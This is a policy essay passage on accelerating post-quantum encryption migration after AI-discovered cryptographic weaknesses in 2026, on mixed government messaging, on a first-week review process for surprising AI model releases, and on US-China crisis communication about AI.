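The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives one reason to start long before a quantum computer can break current encryption: rivals may be storing encrypted American data now to read later. The law firm Skadden (2026) lists intelligence, health records and trade secrets among the data at risk. If a message must stay secret for 20 years and its owner needs four years to change systems, the owner must start 24 years before anyone can break the old encryption. By the same logic, meeting the 2030 deadline instead of the 2035 one would protect five more years of messages.

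Because of the early work, a replacement already existed when the AI companies found weaknesses in some current encryption. According to the joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Organizations that had already started the change could also speed it up. Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, had been working on it for almost a decade and moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027, though all these dates are still only targets.

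This was partly luck, since nobody designed the standards to guard against AI mathematicians. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July 2026 that AI could not have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because the world was already changing its encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI defeats all the hard problems that codes depend on.

That exception is not purely theoretical, because on November 30 Anthropic published a new attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is not practical. It needs quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). But Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in the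 two standards over the long run. The safest investment is therefore "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system, because it would help even if the next flaw were in the replacement.

Delay has caused several problems. No later upgrade can protect data that a rival has already copied. NSA (2026) warns that some devices have encryption built into their hardware or basic software, so buyers who chose older encryption may have to replace the whole device. Certification is also slow. Only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal certificate by September, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

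Mark Dalton points out that much of the work on the NSA's list would take months or years, and that some steps must follow others. An executive order had already required agencies to find out where they used encryption, so any agency that still needed to be told to do this in December 2026 had ignored the order. Dalton advises starting immediately but not rushing to finish, because installing new algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them would cause outages.

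### A week of mixed messages

The announcements of late 2026 also tested how well governments and companies explain a technical danger. Anthropic's paper on the new standards came out on a Monday. On Wednesday the NSA called for faster migration, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately, and eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

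Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Rumors spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem whose solution could in principle undermine most encryption. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On Saturday the government and the two AI companies issued coordinated statements, and an official reassured the public that "bank accounts are not being drained".

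Each message was defensible, but the NSA did not say which discoveries it meant, so readers connected its warning with Monday's paper, as Otto's CyberScoop article did on Wednesday. That made the government appear to be urging everyone to adopt standards that had just become less trustworthy. The companies did not explain until Saturday that the private findings had nothing to do with the paper. Saying so on Wednesday would have revealed little to a hostile codebreaker.

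Langan Riekhof and Lin had recommended in May that governments agree on channels, trusted messengers and procedures before a crisis. Britain's cybersecurity chief, Richard Horne, came closest to a useful public message because he tailored his advice to different organizations. He said those with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up, while most others should take a measured approach.

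### The first week after a surprising release

People misjudged both DeepSeek-R1 and K3 because they drew conclusions before anyone had checked what the developers had shown. A government can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what order to ask its questions in. The timings here are illustrative.

| When | Question | The step is complete when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days 1–2 | What did the developer actually show? | Testers have run the model, or marked the claim as unverified |
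| Days 3–4 | How far is the result from the earlier trend? | Analysts have given the difference in months, with the benchmarks they used |
| Days 5–7 | Which planning assumption failed? | An official has named one from the written list, or reported that none did |
| After that | Which measures would help? | Each measure addresses the failed assumption and has a cost and a review date |

A state need not wait for the last step to take cheap, reversible precautions, which may be justified on the first day if they cost less than the expected loss. For example, if early tests show that a model can break into defended networks, hospitals should hear about it at once.

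Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model on a Monday and says it equals the best American model. By Tuesday night, government testers find that it is only about as good as an American model released six months earlier. By Thursday, analysts report that the trend had pointed to a lag of seven months, so the model is one month early and the alarming headlines about the American lead are wrong.

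But the company also says that it used a tenth of the older American model's training compute. If computing needs fall fourfold a year, six months of normal progress would have halved them. That leaves an unexplained fivefold reduction, well above the threshold of three on the sample indicator list. The claim therefore casts doubt on the assumption that China needs more advanced chips to reach the frontier, even though the public argument is about who is ahead.

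Officials should first look for the cause of the surprise by having American engineers try to reproduce the method while intelligence agencies look for undisclosed chips and for distillation. If the method works, American companies can adopt it, and officials should expect export controls to delay the rival less. If smuggled chips explain the saving, the problem is enforcement of those controls. A crash program to build computing centers would address neither cause.

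The sequence works less well if the rival announces a breakthrough and releases nothing. Testers then have no model to run, and the government may have to say for weeks that it does not know whether the breakthrough is real.

### The case against preparing for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that governments should plan for bad outcomes because leaders seldom choose their crises. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. These cases show that crises overturn agendas, but not which worst cases a government should pay to prepare for. No government could afford to prepare fully for all of them.

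It makes sense to start with measures that help against several dangers. Offline backups, for example, limit the damage from hackers, software failures and fires. Measures that help only if one estimate of a rival's strength is correct should come last, because such estimates can be wrong. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for instance, US estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high.

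Preparation can also provoke the rival. In her essay collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps applies the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. When a state cannot tell whether its rival's preparations are defensive, it assumes the worst and responds in kind. AI preparations are harder to judge because there are no missiles to count. New encryption threatens only foreign spying, but a team that studies how Chinese models break into networks also learns how to break into Chinese networks.

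Fear can also weaken safety at home. Miles Brundage notes in the same collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. A false report that China had caught up could therefore make American AI more dangerous.

Security companies profit from alarm because they sell the remedies, and several of the AI companies that warned of imminent attacks also sell tools for defense. They may still be right, but officials should ask for evidence that government testers can check. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews of past surprises to examine why policymakers had no contingency plan and what damage their inaction caused. This would correct the habit of blaming only the intelligence agencies. But if reviewers count only the harm from inaction, officials will learn to overreact, so reviews should also cover money that governments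 spent on threats that never appeared.

Other critics think caution wastes the time that matters most. If AI is speeding up AI research, a week early on could be worth months later. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The harm from a week's delay depends on the measure. Replacing encryption takes years, so spending a week checking the facts makes almost no difference. During a cyberattack hours matter, and the remedy is for leaders to grant authority in advance. The critics' case is strongest for political decisions that cannot be undone. For example, no government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that might want to restrict such models has to set its policy before the release.

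### Communication between Washington and Beijing

Kreps thinks rivals could reduce the danger of panic by letting each other see some of their progress. Publishing test results, rough figures for computing power and basic information about new models would let each side update its expectations gradually, without having to open its code. She concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

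Checking what the other side says would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. But a state that wanted to hide a military model would have a strong incentive to leave off the watermark.

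Communication during a crisis is a smaller goal and needs less trust. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar channel for AI would be useful if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals. Beijing could deny involvement and share what it knew about the attackers, and Washington could explain which of its countermeasures were defensive. A denial might be false, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that cyberattacks and sabotage may never be traced to their source. Both governments would still have more information than they would without the channel.

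The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear decisions shows that the two countries can make a narrow commitment without inspections. A hotline and a few such commitments could help keep an incident from growing into a war. But neither government would learn from them what the other's unreleased models can do.
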